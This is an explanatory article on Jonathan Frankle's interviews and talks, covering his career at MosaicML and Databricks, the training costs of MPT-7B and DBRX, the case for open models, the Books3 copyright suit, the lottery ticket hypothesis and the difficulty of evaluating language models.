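# Jonathan Frankle's interviews, podcasts and talks on AI

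## Who is Jonathan Frankle, and where has he spoken about AI?

Jonathan Frankle is a computer scientist and the chief AI scientist of Databricks, a company whose software lets businesses store and analyse their data and use it to build AI systems. He joined in 2023, when Databricks bought MosaicML, a startup that worked on making AI models cheaper to train and sold companies tools to train their own. Researchers know him best for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the claim he made with his doctoral adviser, Michael Carbin, that a neural network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task equally well on its own. He publishes papers, but he has mostly explained his wider views on AI in podcasts, press interviews and conference talks.

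### Career

Frankle took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Princeton, where he worked on the theory of programming languages. In *Jonathan Frankle*, an April 2023 episode of Weights & Biases' podcast Gradient Dissent, he says he then spent a year in Washington teaching at a law school and working on technology policy. After that he went to MIT for a doctorate, wrote a paper on cryptography and "stumbled" into machine learning, a subject he had never taken a class in before graduate school. He told the host, Lukas Biewald, that these topics are linked by being messy and hard to measure, with no neat proof to settle them.

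At Georgetown's law school, Frankle taught programming to law students and worked on a report about police use of face recognition in the United States. He still rates that report above his best-known research. On UX Magazine's podcast Invisible Machines, he said the report changed laws and made ordinary people think about what privacy they would trade for security, while the lottery ticket paper, with some 4,000 citations, "made a bunch of grad students excited". The Org's career listing, *Jonathan Frankle*, also lists him as an adjunct professor of law at Georgetown and an invited expert on AI for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

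MosaicML was founded in 2021, and accounts differ on whether Frankle was a founder. The Kempner Institute, a Harvard research centre, names Hanlin Tang and Naveen Rao as the founders in its 2023 announcement, *Generative AI Platform Developed by Kempner’s Jonathan Frankle Acquired by Databricks*, and describes Frankle as founding adviser and chief scientist. MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models* names both Frankle and Carbin as co-founders. The accounts probably differ because his role grew. According to Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks, Masterclass Edition*, he had resisted joining any startup in earnest and began at MosaicML as an adviser. His work there then delayed his doctorate. He says in Latent Space's May 2023 podcast *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity* that he was "99% done" for two years because he had better things to do than write a dissertation.

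He finally defended it in the spring of 2023. In the last week of June, Databricks announced it would buy MosaicML for about $1.3 billion. An interviewer later suggested that selling the company had been somewhat unselfish, and Frankle responded by citing the price. He also said that MosaicML had needed a lot of luck.

Many biographies leave it unclear whether Frankle took up his Harvard appointment. The university appointed him assistant professor of computer science before he had his doctorate, and introductions from 2023 already used the title. Frankle corrected one of them on Latent Space, saying he had "yet to start". That June the Kempner Institute listed him as affiliate faculty and expected him to continue advising and mentoring there, a much smaller role than a professorship. Jason Hiner, in *Why Databricks rejects AI lock-in*, an interview from the company's 2026 Data + AI Summit,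 writes that the job Frankle got through the MosaicML purchase is the only one he has held since his PhD. So it seems he never took up the Harvard post. On Invisible Machines, Frankle explained such choices by saying that he goes where he can change the most, and that he might be in academia or government if he could change more there.

Hiner also confirms that Frankle's current title is chief AI scientist. Frankle described the job to him as the company's "risk budget". His team tries things that may fail, and some of them were presented in the keynote at the 2026 summit while others were not. The team, Mosaic Research, has more than thirty research scientists, according to UX Magazine's *Jonathan Frankle*, and works on model training, reinforcement learning and ways of testing AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Bloomberg's *Databricks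 AI Chief to Exit, Launch a New Computer Startup* reported in September 2025 that Rao, formerly MosaicML's chief executive, was leaving his post as the company's head of AI to start a firm making a new type of computer.

### How a language model comes about

Frankle's interviewers usually know the field, and he seldom stops to explain the basics.

A language model is a neural network, which amounts to a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. At the start these have random values and the network produces gibberish. Engineers then feed it text in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 4,000 tokens make roughly 3,000 English words. At each point in the text the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program checks those probabilities against the token that did come next. The usual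 penalty, or loss, is

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The program calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss, then moves each one a small step that way. It repeats this with more text.

This first stage, pretraining, is the most expensive. MPT-7B, a model that MosaicML released in 2023, has seven billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not especially good at doing what a user asks. Fine-tuning continues the training at far lower cost on a smaller set of examples suited to one use, such as conversation or story-writing. Reinforcement learning is another way to continue training. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts,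 and training makes attempts like those more likely.

Almost all large language models since 2017 use the same network design, the transformer. Its central operation, attention, computes how much each of the other available tokens should count when the network processes a given token.

Anyone can download an open model's parameters, sometimes under a licence that limits their use. Customers of a closed model can only send in text and get text back. Frankle thinks this difference matters less than it seems to. On Invisible Machines, he argued that a company that spends weeks rewording its instructions to a closed model is still training something, with English words as the parameters. He imagined a prompt made of apparently random emoji that raised accuracy on a task by half, and said that using it would be basically the same thing as fine-tuning. The processes are similar, since both involve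 adjusting something and checking whether results improve. But the owner of a closed model can change or withdraw it, and the carefully tuned words may then stop working.

### From research to customers

When Biewald interviewed him in 2023, Frankle was days away from defending his thesis. They first discussed pruning, the practice of deleting connections from a trained network. Frankle raised scientific questions about why people train networks the way they do and which of their habits make any difference. The conversation then turned to MosaicML.

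In May, Frankle and his colleague Abhinav Venigalla discussed on Latent Space how their company built MPT-7B, from choosing the training text to the problem of judging the result. They also appeared together in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Model, Your Weights with MosaicML's Abhi Venigalla and Jonathan Frankle* (2023), where they talked at length about MosaicML's customers and what they wanted their own models for. Frankle first appeared on Invisible Machines during the same months. According to UX Magazine's *The Mixologist Mindset*, he talked about how the choice of training text shapes a model, so that a model trained on Reddit writes like Reddit.

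After the purchase, he increasingly discussed AI from the customer's point of view. In Unsupervised Learning's *Chief AI Scientist of Databricks Jonathan Frankle on Why New Model Architectures* (2024), he discussed when a company should pretrain a model and when it should only fine-tune one. Databricks had more than 12,000 customers at the time. Madrona's *AI+Data in the Enterprise* covered the move from excitement about AI to regular use of it. In an interview with theCUBE, a business-technology video channel, during a week of programmes on retail, he advised starting with a basic system and improving it from feedback. The technical episodes also addressed customers' needs. Eye on AI's *Jonathan Frankle*, for example, covered TAO, a Databricks method for tuning a model when a company has no correct answers to train it on.

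His focus then shifted to testing. Databricks' *Jonathan Frankle* lists a talk on evaluation from first principles as one of his two sessions at the 2025 summit, and at Radical Ventures he called evaluation what really holds companies back. When he returned to Invisible Machines, he compared language models to nuclear fusion in a world that had forgotten to build power lines. UX Magazine's *Nuclear Fusion, No Power Lines* took its title from the remark and places the visit three years after his first. He said he now wanted to work on specification, meaning how a person can state what an AI system should do precisely enough for anyone to check whether it does it.

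In 2026, Frankle also raised the governance of agents with Hiner. He disagrees with a common assumption among companies that an agent with an employee's permissions is as safe as the employee, because an agent can work at a scale, and connect pieces of information in ways, that no employee would have the time or imagination for. For instance, an agent can read all of the thousands of files an employee may have access to, while the employee might open only twenty.

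Frankle partly describes this change as a researcher gradually learning what matters in practice. He told Hiner that without customers he would be "just pushing numbers around". A plainer explanation is that he talks about what his employer sells. He talked about training at MosaicML, which sold it, and now talks about running, testing and supervising AI systems, which companies do on the platform Databricks sells. The interviews don't show which explanation is right, and both may be. He also hasn't given up building models. In the conversation with Hiner, he put custom models first among the things on his mind, because he thinks training its own is the best way for Databricks to get fast and cheap ones.

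| Date | Programme | Host | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | Invisible Machines, from UX Magazine | Robb Wilson and Josh Tyson | Podcast | Choosing training data |
| April 2023 | Gradient Dissent, from Weights & Biases | Lukas Biewald | Podcast | Pruning, the lottery ticket hypothesis, MosaicML |
| 20 May 2023 | Latent Space | Alessio Fanelli and Swyx | Podcast, with Venigalla | Building MPT-7B |
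| 16 June 2023 | The Cognitive Revolution | Nathan Labenz | Podcast, with Venigalla | Custom models and who buys them |
| 12 November 2024 | Unsupervised Learning | Jacob Effron | Podcast | Pretraining or fine-tuning, new network designs, policy |
| Early 2025 | Founded & Funded, from Madrona | Jon Turow | Podcast | From hype to adoption |
| 2025 | Data + AI Summit, held by Databricks | None | Two conference sessions | Evaluation; new products |
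| 12 June 2025 | Eye on AI | Craig Smith | Podcast | Tuning models without labelled data |
| Undated, after the 2023 purchase | theCUBE | Not named | Video interview | AI in retail |
| 7 January 2026 | Radical Talks, from Radical Ventures | Vin Sachi | Class for startup founders | Evaluation, life after the purchase |
| About 2026 | Invisible Machines, from UX Magazine | Robb Wilson and Josh Tyson | Podcast | Specification, putting AI to use |
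| 2026 | The Deep View | Jason Hiner | Newsletter interview | Custom models, governing agents |

### Reading interviews as evidence

Frankle speaks for a company that sells AI tools, and sometimes he is simply promoting them. He told Hiner that it had been "nothing short of extraordinary" to watch Genie, a Databricks product that answers questions about a company's data, work on Databricks' own records. He said he checks Genie by asking about products whose complicated figures he already knows, or by asking Genie and the salesperson the same question about a customer and comparing their answers. Those are sensible checks, and he volunteered that the product was "far from perfect". But he gave no count of right and wrong answers, and he was checking his own employer's product. Databricks also paid for Hiner's trip to the summit, as the newsletter disclosed.

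His remarks against his own interest deserve more weight. For example, Databricks had just announced a product for governing agents when he raised the subject himself and said he would be lying if he claimed to have found "the silver bullet".

Several of his hosts have money in the industry. Madrona, Radical Ventures and Redpoint Ventures (the firm behind Unsupervised Learning) invest in startups, and one of the two Latent Space hosts was a partner at the investor Decibel. Oracle, which rents out computing power for AI, sponsored the Eye on AI episode. Few of these interviewers had much reason to ask whether companies need the products at all, but they could still ask well-informed questions. Biewald, whose company sells software to people who train models, pressed Frankle on the lottery ticket experiment until the weak point of the argument came out.

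Some of these sources also don't give Frankle's exact words. Radical Ventures summarized the January 2026 class in its own words, apart from a few quotations such as "quaint", which is how he described early research into efficient training. Hiner edited his interview with Frankle for length and clarity. Software produced the Gradient Dissent transcript, which renders MosaicML as "Mosaic, AML", Lukas Biewald as "Lucas de Waal" and, more confusingly, "subnetwork" as "Seven Network". The Latent Space transcript has "perimeter" for "parameter" in "7 billion perimeter model", and at one point Frankle seems to reply to himself, so one of the two turns is probably Venigalla's. It also has him saying that the training run went "straight through 200, an intervention". Based on the show's introduction, he must have meant that the run cost about $200,000 and needed no human intervention.

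## Why does he want AI training to be cheap and research to be open?

Frankle wants training to be cheap because he thinks researchers can't understand AI models without training many of them. On Latent Space in 2023, he compared the work to biology, where nobody would draw a conclusion from testing a drug on one cell. He said that science takes dozens of experiments, and that in machine learning an experiment often means training a model. When he cleared out his storage after his doctorate, he deleted more than a million saved models.

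He also remembers being shut out as a student. He wasn't in a machine learning lab and had no GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, though his friends did. He began the lottery ticket experiments on his laptop and had to beg for a single GPU to continue. "Why can't we all participate?" he asked when MIT EECS interviewed him in 2024.

Another reason is scientific curiosity. OpenAI had shown that scaling leads to very capable models, and Frankle hoped that it wasn't the only way to get them. Though he dislikes comparisons with the brain, he noted that it doesn't need megawatts of power. He explored how small and efficient a good model can be in his doctorate, and continued to pursue that question at MosaicML.

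The company's early savings came from combining many small changes. It used 17 of them to make an image classifier train four times faster, and Frankle told MIT EECS that "the trick was that there was no trick". New designs were easier to speed up than old ones because nobody had yet removed their inefficiencies. He said on Latent Space that a roughly twelvefold saving on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had been easier than smaller savings on older networks.

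### What MPT-7B cost

MosaicML had to show its customers that its methods worked. Ross Wightman, an AI researcher, had challenged the company on Twitter to "show us the pudding". MosaicML responded with MPT-7B, which it trained on a trillion tokens in 9.5 days, using 440 GPUs, for about $200,000.

440 GPUs × 9.5 days × 24 hours ≈ 100,000 GPU-hours

$200,000 ÷ 100,000 GPU-hours ≈ $2 per GPU-hour

That price covered only the final run. Abhinav Venigalla, who led the training, said the project had taken six to twelve months, and Frankle joked that Venigalla had wanted to kill him for trying to use all the GPUs on data experiments. Dozens of experiments at $200,000 each would still cost millions, so a student would have to work with much smaller models. Venigalla answered that a company with many customers can pay for the experiments once and pass on what it learns. He recalled a Google paper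 on batch size, a training setting, that must have cost a few million dollars to produce and saved everyone else the expense.

Venigalla also explained why MosaicML trained MPT-7B for so long. The Chinchilla scaling rule, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022, gives the best split of a fixed training budget between parameters and tokens. For a model with seven billion parameters, it works out to about 140 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. MosaicML trained MPT-7B on seven times as many, so people inside the company nicknamed it "llongboi".

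The cost of training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. For the same money, a model that followed the rule would have had N parameters and 20N tokens:

N × 20N = 7 billion × 1 trillion

N ≈ 19 billion parameters, with about 370 billion tokens

According to the rule, this larger model would have predicted text better. But it would also have needed about 2.7 times as much computing for every token it read or wrote, whenever someone used it. Venigalla said people were trying to run such models on home computers and even phones. A small model with more training than the rule recommended suited them better.

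Long runs on many GPUs also break down. Venigalla said that a run on 512 GPUs failed about every two days, or about once per 1,000 GPU-days. MPT-7B took about 4,200 GPU-days, so MosaicML could expect about four failures. Each failure stops the whole run. Every GPU processes its own share of the text, and then they must all average the adjustments they calculated before any can continue. Frankle contrasted this with a large database, which keeps copies on several machines and survives the loss of one.

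Some months earlier, MosaicML's engineers had been getting up at two in the morning to find the broken machine and restart the job. They automated the steps one at a time. After a failure, a monitoring program now stopped the job, tested the machines, set aside any faulty ones and restarted from the latest saved copy of the model. The software was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same results, so the run continued as it would have without the failure. Venigalla recalled a failure at perhaps 2 a.m. that the system fixed within minutes while the team slept. MosaicML said the run had needed no human intervention, meaning that software had dealt with the failures.

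### DBRX

In March 2024, less than a year after MPT-7B, Databricks released DBRX, a far larger open model. It has 132 billion parameters but uses only 36 billion at a time. DBRX is a mixture of experts, which means that parts of the network come in several versions, called experts, and the model picks a few of them for each token. It picks 4 of 16, which allows 1,820 combinations, while rival open models picked 2 of 8, which allows 28. Databricks' *Introducing DBRX* reports that the wider choice improved quality. The company trained the model on 12 trillion tokens with 3,072 GPUs, and the main work took three months.

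*DBRX*, an analysis published by the newsletter Interconnects in launch week, put the model's cost at $10 million to $30 million, and at least double that for a company starting from nothing. The low end looks plausible, since three months on 3,072 GPUs is at most 6.6 million GPU-hours. That would cost about $13 million at MPT-7B's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, though DBRX used newer chips.

The cost of a leading open model had therefore risen at least fiftyfold in ten months. Over the same period, the cost of reaching a given quality fell. Databricks trained a small relative of DBRX with 3.7 times less computing than MPT-7B, and it nearly matched MPT-7B's score on the company's own set of tests. Better data was a large part of the reason. A model the size of MPT-7B slightly beat MPT-7B after training on half as many tokens of the new data. Cheaper training helps a student repeat last year's work,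 but the student still can't afford to train the newest models and depends on someone else to pay for the training and release the result. Frankle's wish for cheap training therefore leads to his wish for openness.

Databricks tested DBRX against other open models on two broad collections of tests. On Hugging Face's public leaderboard, DBRX averaged 74.5% and Mixtral, the next best, averaged 72.7%. On the company's own collection of more than 30 tasks, DBRX scored 66.8% and the next best model scored 60.7%. DBRX also beat GPT-3.5 on most tests, but it scored below GPT-4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 73.7% to GPT-4's 86.4%. Databricks chose the tests and ran many of them itself, but Interconnects tried the model and reached a similar view, calling it solid and below GPT-4.

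Frankle told MIT EECS that DBRX proved "you can build the best open-source LLM in the world with Databricks". He said that DBRX could beat closed models at a particular task with a little fine-tuning, but that nobody should expect it to beat GPT at everything. The work went less smoothly than it had on MPT-7B. Naveen Rao, then his colleague, told Analytics India Magazine that the release was a month or two late, partly because the supplier's GPU cluster was often unstable.

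Some critics doubted that DBRX was really open. Halfacree pointed out in *Databricks Releases DBRX, a State-of-the-Art Generative AI LLM* that its licence forbids using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model". A company also needs separate permission once it has more than 700 million monthly users. The user limit affects almost nobody, but the ban affects researchers, who often use one model's output to train another. Interconnects found the terms surprisingly restrictive and suspected that the ban on using outputs didn't come from the team's leaders, since its author's acquaintances at Mosaic didn't want it. That explanation came from an outsider, and it excuses the leaders more than it defends the ban.

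### The case for open research

Frankle's main argument for openness is that it speeds up progress. Each big lab has "a bit of a monoculture", he said on Latent Space, and the field moved forward because labs exchanged ideas. When he talks to policymakers, he usually raises the fear that innovation will slow without openness. By May 2023 he thought the labs had already closed up. He felt that MosaicML, with about 15 researchers, was one of the biggest open research labs left in industry, which he found sad.

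As a warning, he repeated what people in academia were telling him, that university research on information retrieval, the science behind search engines, disappeared in 1999 because Google had arrived with data no university could match. The story is exaggerated, as academics still publish on the subject. It also doesn't quite support his argument, because web search kept improving after much of the best work moved inside companies. It shows that outsiders can lose the means to take part, but not that the technology slows down as a result. It is hard to test whether AI would have advanced faster with more sharing.

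He didn't expect open models to drive out closed ones. When asked which would win, he compared them to Linux and Windows, which he said had both won. Linux runs a huge number of servers, and Microsoft is still very profitable. He wouldn't put Linux on his own laptop, because he wants wifi and printing to work. Similarly, many customers used both OpenAI and MosaicML. He would never have promised them a model as good as GPT-4, but with their own model they could keep their data to themselves and customise as much as they liked.

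MosaicML also had a business reason to share. It made money from training tools and custom models, so publishing its findings cost it little, and its open models served as demonstrations. Frankle said it would be "a disaster for our business if we didn't share", though the company kept some work for customers only. This business motive makes his commitment to sharing easier to believe, but it gives other labs little reason to copy him. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its models, so sharing them would mean giving away its product. Databricks had a similar motive for releasing DBRX. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks open-sources its own large language model, DBRX* (2024), the company hoped the release would encourage customers to leave commercial models.

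Venigalla added that an open community helps safety because more people look for a model's problems. Neither man discussed the usual objection, that a developer can't take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

### Books3 and the authors' lawsuit

Openness caused MosaicML trouble within days of MPT-7B's release. One of the versions published alongside the main model, StoryWriter, was fine-tuned on books so that it could read and continue very long texts. The team gave it *The Great Gatsby* and had it write epilogues. The books used for fine-tuning came from Books3, a large collection of pirated books, and MosaicML had released StoryWriter under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

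One critic in particular objected on Twitter. Frankle said the company switched to a more restrictive licence for a couple of hours, talked late into the night and then switched back. He dismissed the critic as someone who wanted a lot of attention. But he regretted releasing the model at almost the same time as Hollywood's writers went on strike, partly over AI-written scripts. His team had been too busy to notice the strike. He said that in hindsight he might have released a programming model instead, "because we seem to have no problem putting programmers out of work".

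He left the copyright question to lawyers and told users to consult their own. His objection to the critic was that people had designed open-source licences to make others share, and it was strange to use one to close things off. Ten months later, DBRX's licence closed things off in much the same way.

Authors sued Databricks in 2024. Hershberger (2026), in *Authors’ Copyright Suit Against Databricks Will Continue*, names the plaintiffs as Stewart O'Nan, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene, Rebecca Makkai and Jason Reynolds, who claim that MosaicML used Books3 to train MPT. According to their lawyers' statement, Saveri Law Firm's *DATABRICKS, INC. ACCUSED OF COPYRIGHT INFRINGEMENT*, they want damages, an order against further infringement and the destruction of the copies.

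The authors later added claims about DBRX, which failed at first. Databricks had published little about that model's data. Willison's *Annotated DBRX system prompt* (2024) found that the standing instructions for its public demo told the model it had not learned from copyrighted books, while a programmer's comment beside them called the text "likely not entirely accurate". The comment explained that the model tended to believe everything it knew about had been in its training data. In August 2025, Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the DBRX claims as too vague, while the MPT claims continued (Bloomberg Law, *Databricks Beats Authors’ Copyright Claims Over One AI Model*, 2025). MosaicML's openness about Books3 probably made it the easier target. A company that reads the ruling this way has a good reason to say less about its data, which is the opposite of what Frankle wants.

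Secrecy didn't protect Databricks for long. The authors got more evidence from the company through the court process and amended their complaint, and in April 2026 Breyer refused to dismiss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Both sides have since asked him to rule without a trial on whether the companies infringed copyright and whether their actions count as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, counts only a handful of AI copyright suits that have reached this stage. The court moved the hearing from 30 October 2026 to 18 December, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026), so the question Frankle left to the lawyers is still open.

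### From building open models to offering a choice

Databricks promised "much more to come" when it released DBRX. Less than eight months later, Frankle told the podcast Unsupervised Learning that others had open models "exceedingly well covered", according to an automated summary by TubeGraph. He pointed to Meta's huge investments and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group. Databricks would work on what those groups left undone, such as helping customers test their systems and use imperfect data.

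By January 2026, some early efficiency research, including his own, seemed "quaint" to him. Radical Ventures explains that finding the small networks inside large ones took too much computing, and that sparse training, which leaves out most of a network's connections, was hard to use at scale. But five months later he made clear to Hiner that he hadn't given up on cheap models.

In the same class, he described open releases as a form of proof. Researchers don't accept bold claims without evidence, and publishing a model lets them check. Radical Ventures adds that Databricks' decisions to release are "rarely ideological". In 2023, Frankle had said that he believed in openness "fundamentally" and was an academic at heart. His reasoning changed less than these statements suggest, because MPT-7B was already released in reply to someone who wanted proof. But the later explanations no longer include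 the idea that a company should share as a service to science.

In 2026 he talked more about the customer's freedom to leave. He told Hiner that Databricks uses open formats, so clients can take their data out whenever they like and he has to "win your business every day". He said a company that locks its customers in has made things too easy for itself and will "atrophy". He also wants customers to be able to choose between open, closed and custom models. A company can offer buyers this kind of openness without publishing any research.

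Databricks' own figures suggest that customers are using the choice of model suppliers. Its AI Index, published in November 2026, covers more than 10,000 organisations that reach AI models through Unity Gateway, a Databricks service. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reported that 64% of them had used only one model supplier in July, compared with 28% by 2 November. The measure exaggerates the change because it counts every supplier a company has tried since 20 July, even once, so a company's total can never go down. These companies also all still depend on the gateway.

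Open models' share of the tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts rose from 7.3% in July to about 33% in September, then levelled off as OpenAI cut its prices. It was 30.9% in early November. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a higher share at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, where open models accounted for 56% of the tokens passing through its gateway in August. The two services have different customers, so neither figure represents the whole market.

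Companies no longer have a quality reason to avoid open models, at least for programming. Three open models were among the ten best on Databricks' test of coding tasks from its own engineers, and DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 each solved 93.1%. Closed models are not always the expensive choice, either. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, both closed, each solved 89.1%, but Luna cost an average of $0.05 per task and Opus $1.62, according to Le Monde Informatique.

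The open models named in Databricks' usage charts come from three Chinese companies, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, rather than from the groups Frankle relied on in 2024. Meta's Llama still counts towards the open total, but DBRX isn't on the list of models included in it.

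## What does he say is not yet known about training and testing AI models?

Frankle wants cheap training partly because it would let researchers run more experiments, and he thinks they understand very little about the models they build. "I think we have a crisis of science in ML [machine learning]," he said in Imbue's *Jonathan Frankle, MIT* (2021). His adviser, Carbin, kept comparing the field to programming in the 1970s, when large systems often collapsed because nobody had worked out how to organise them. Frankle looked for questions whose answer would be worth publishing whether it was yes or no. The one that made his name was why neural networks need so many parameters.

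### The lottery ticket hypothesis

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) notes that researchers could already prune more than 90% of a trained network's parameters without reducing its accuracy. Training the small network from the start would take much less computation, but when researchers tried this, the network learned slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle told Weights & Biases that one of his professors at MIT had a possible explanation, which was that a network may need more room to learn something than to know it, just as it is harder to learn calculus than to remember its rules.

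Frankle and Carbin found that the starting values made the difference. They trained a network, deleted the parameters closest to zero, set each of the others back to the exact random value it had before training, and trained what was left. Then they repeated the procedure, in most cases removing about 20% of the remaining parameters each time:

share left after n rounds ≈ 0.8ⁿ

after 7 rounds: 0.8⁷ ≈ 21%

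after 15 rounds: 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5%

They called the small network a winning ticket if, when trained alone from those values, it became at least as accurate as the full network in no more training steps. Let θ₀ be the starting values and m a list of zeros and ones that marks which parameters to keep. The hypothesis is that some m, with far fewer ones than the network has parameters, makes m ⊙ θ₀ a winning ticket, where ⊙ multiplies each value by its own zero or one.

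They tested this on Lenet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and on five networks that sort small photographs into ten classes.

| Network | Parameters in full network | Share kept | Accuracy compared with full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenet | 266,000 | 13.5% | 0.3 points higher |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 4.6% | 3.4 points higher |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 11.1% | 3.5 points higher |
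| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 26.4% | 3.3 points higher |
| Resnet-18 | 271,000 | 27.1% | Equal, at 90.5% |
| VGG-19 | 20 million | As little as 1.5% | Higher |

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept a ticket's connections but gave them new random values. At 21% of Lenet's size, the ticket with its original values learned 2.5 times faster than the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. Another group had reported that pruned networks train well from new random values. Frankle and Carbin got the same result on VGG-19 when they removed up to 80% of the parameters, but the original values mattered when they removed more.

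The two deeper networks, Resnet-18 and VGG-19, also produced no winning tickets at their usual training settings. The method worked only when the size of each adjustment rose gradually from zero, and for Resnet-18 it also had to stay smaller than usual. In a follow-up, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle and colleagues found that larger networks needed their values from shortly after the start of training rather than their initial values. He allowed for this when he told Biewald that the spare parameters could be removed at the beginning "or nearly at the beginning".

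The name suggests that big networks learn well because they hold more tickets and so are more likely to hold a winner, an explanation the paper offers only as an untested conjecture. Biewald assumed that the small network must be responsible for the full network's performance. Frankle replied that the experiment shows only that the small network is sufficient to learn the task, and that it may have done nothing useful inside the large one. He asked what would happen if someone deleted only the winning ticket and trained the other 90%. Biewald guessed that the network would rely on a different 10%, and Frankle agreed, adding that nobody had shown it relied on any 10% at all. To settle this, he would have to try every possible smaller network, and even Lenet contains 2²⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰ of them. He discussed problems with the wording of the hypothesis again that October, on The Gradient's podcast episode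 *From Lottery Tickets to LLMs* (2023).

He called the work "a bit of a swing and a miss" as a way to save money. Finding a ticket requires training the full network first, often fifteen times or more, and the ticket then offers little gain on ordinary chips. Pruning leaves zeros scattered through the network, and Venigalla explained on Latent Space that most hardware can't multiply such a grid of numbers any faster than a full one. The exception he gave was Cerebras, a chip company he used to work for, which had designed its chips with sparse networks in mind. Removing parameters in regular blocks would suit ordinary chips better, but Frankle said that every bit of regularity makes the model worse. Removing whole neurons, the units that the parameters connect, just produces a smaller network. By then Frankle was opening his MosaicML talks with a picture of a crossed-out lottery ticket. Liu,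 Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, still listed efficiency, scalability and the lack of an agreed way to run the experiments among the open problems.

Another form of sparsity, mixture of experts, did prove useful. Venigalla mentioned in the same conversation that MosaicML was looking at it, and DBRX used it ten months later. For each token, DBRX leaves out whole blocks of parameters, so GPUs can skip the computation for them. The blocks stay in the model, and other tokens can still use them.

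### What should go into the training text?

Frankle used many of MosaicML's GPUs on data experiments for MPT-7B because he didn't know what to train it on. He came away thinking "gosh, we know nothing". While his team was building the model, he went back to Georgetown's law school, showed a class his data sources and the number of tokens in each, and asked the students to design a better mixture. They knew nothing about language models but still came up with the main trade-offs, such as that including more text in other languages leaves less room for English.

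The oddest result was that C4, a collection Google had made from a single 2019 copy of the web, seemed "unbeatable", and Frankle couldn't explain why. Its filter threw out anything that mentioned JavaScript, contained a curly brace or used a word from a list of bad words, which included "gay". Frankle thought this looked silly. His team had removed any overlap between C4 and the team's tests, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. He also couldn't explain why the English portion of mC4, a later collection supposedly made by applying the same filter to more of the web, did much worse.

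He also had no rule for trading quality against quantity. A model could train on the world's best 10 billion tokens a hundred times, or on a trillion fresh tokens of poor text once. Both come to a trillion tokens of training, and he guessed that the best choice lay somewhere in between. That same month, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, and that the benefit of further repeats then faded. Most of the hundred passes would therefore add little, but the finding leaves open how much extra quality is worth.

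Frankle said he had seen "zero evidence" that training a model partly on program code makes it better at reasoning in general, though many people in the field believed it did. He had heard only a rumour that one of the GPT-3 models had started out as a code model. He was equally unconvinced that spending extra training time on Wikipedia helped.

That was a fair description in May 2023, but it soon became outdated. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Code improved their scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, which would raise a score of 50 to about 54. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen found that code helped with mathematics, but larger amounts of it could hurt performance on grammar and general knowledge.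 There is now good evidence that code has a modest effect, which depends on the task. The reason is less clear. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Waheed and colleagues fine-tuned models on deliberately damaged code and found that damaging its structure did more harm than damaging its meaning. They also found that pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, could work as well as real code.

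Frankle couldn't explain much else about training either. He told Biewald that something about attention was fundamental, but he didn't know what. MosaicML sped up training with rules of thumb, such as using blurrier images or shorter sentences early on, when models seemed to learn little of importance. He called the work "artisanal" and expected it to stay that way, since nobody could predict a change's effect without training the model to the end.

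### Why he doesn't trust papers

Frankle's rule is "to believe nothing until I've implemented it myself". He brought it up on Latent Space when the hosts asked about new methods that were supposed to let models handle much longer texts by replacing exact attention with approximations that need less compute. MosaicML had tried the methods in many promising papers and found that the authors had left out a caveat or chosen data that made the method look good. It therefore kept exact attention, which it knew worked, in MPT-7B. When the hosts asked him to name an overrated paper, he refused because he didn't think any of the authors had acted out of malice, and he blamed their incentives instead.

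He was less guarded with Biewald about the famous papers of 2014 to 2017. One introduced batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. According to Frankle, its inventors said it cured a problem called "internal covariate shift", a term they had made up, but never tested whether the problem existed. He said researchers in his own field, pruning, could usually make a network two to ten times smaller, and that those who reported a hundred times had usually chosen a setup that would give "gaudy looking numbers". He thought standards had since risen and hoped his own work had helped.

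The rule is sound, but few readers of a paper about large models can afford to follow it.

### From reading answers to measuring them

Frankle's results on training data depended on tests he didn't trust. Many were multiple-choice tests, in which the tester either has the model produce a letter or calculates which answer the model assigns the highest probability. But people ask models to write things. For summaries and other free text, researchers used automatic scores that count how many words match a reference answer, so a good summary in different words scores badly. Human graders are better but too expensive to use every ten minutes during training. Venigalla added that models as small as MPT-7B barely beat guessing on the hardest questions, so researchers couldn't use those questions to tell which version was better.

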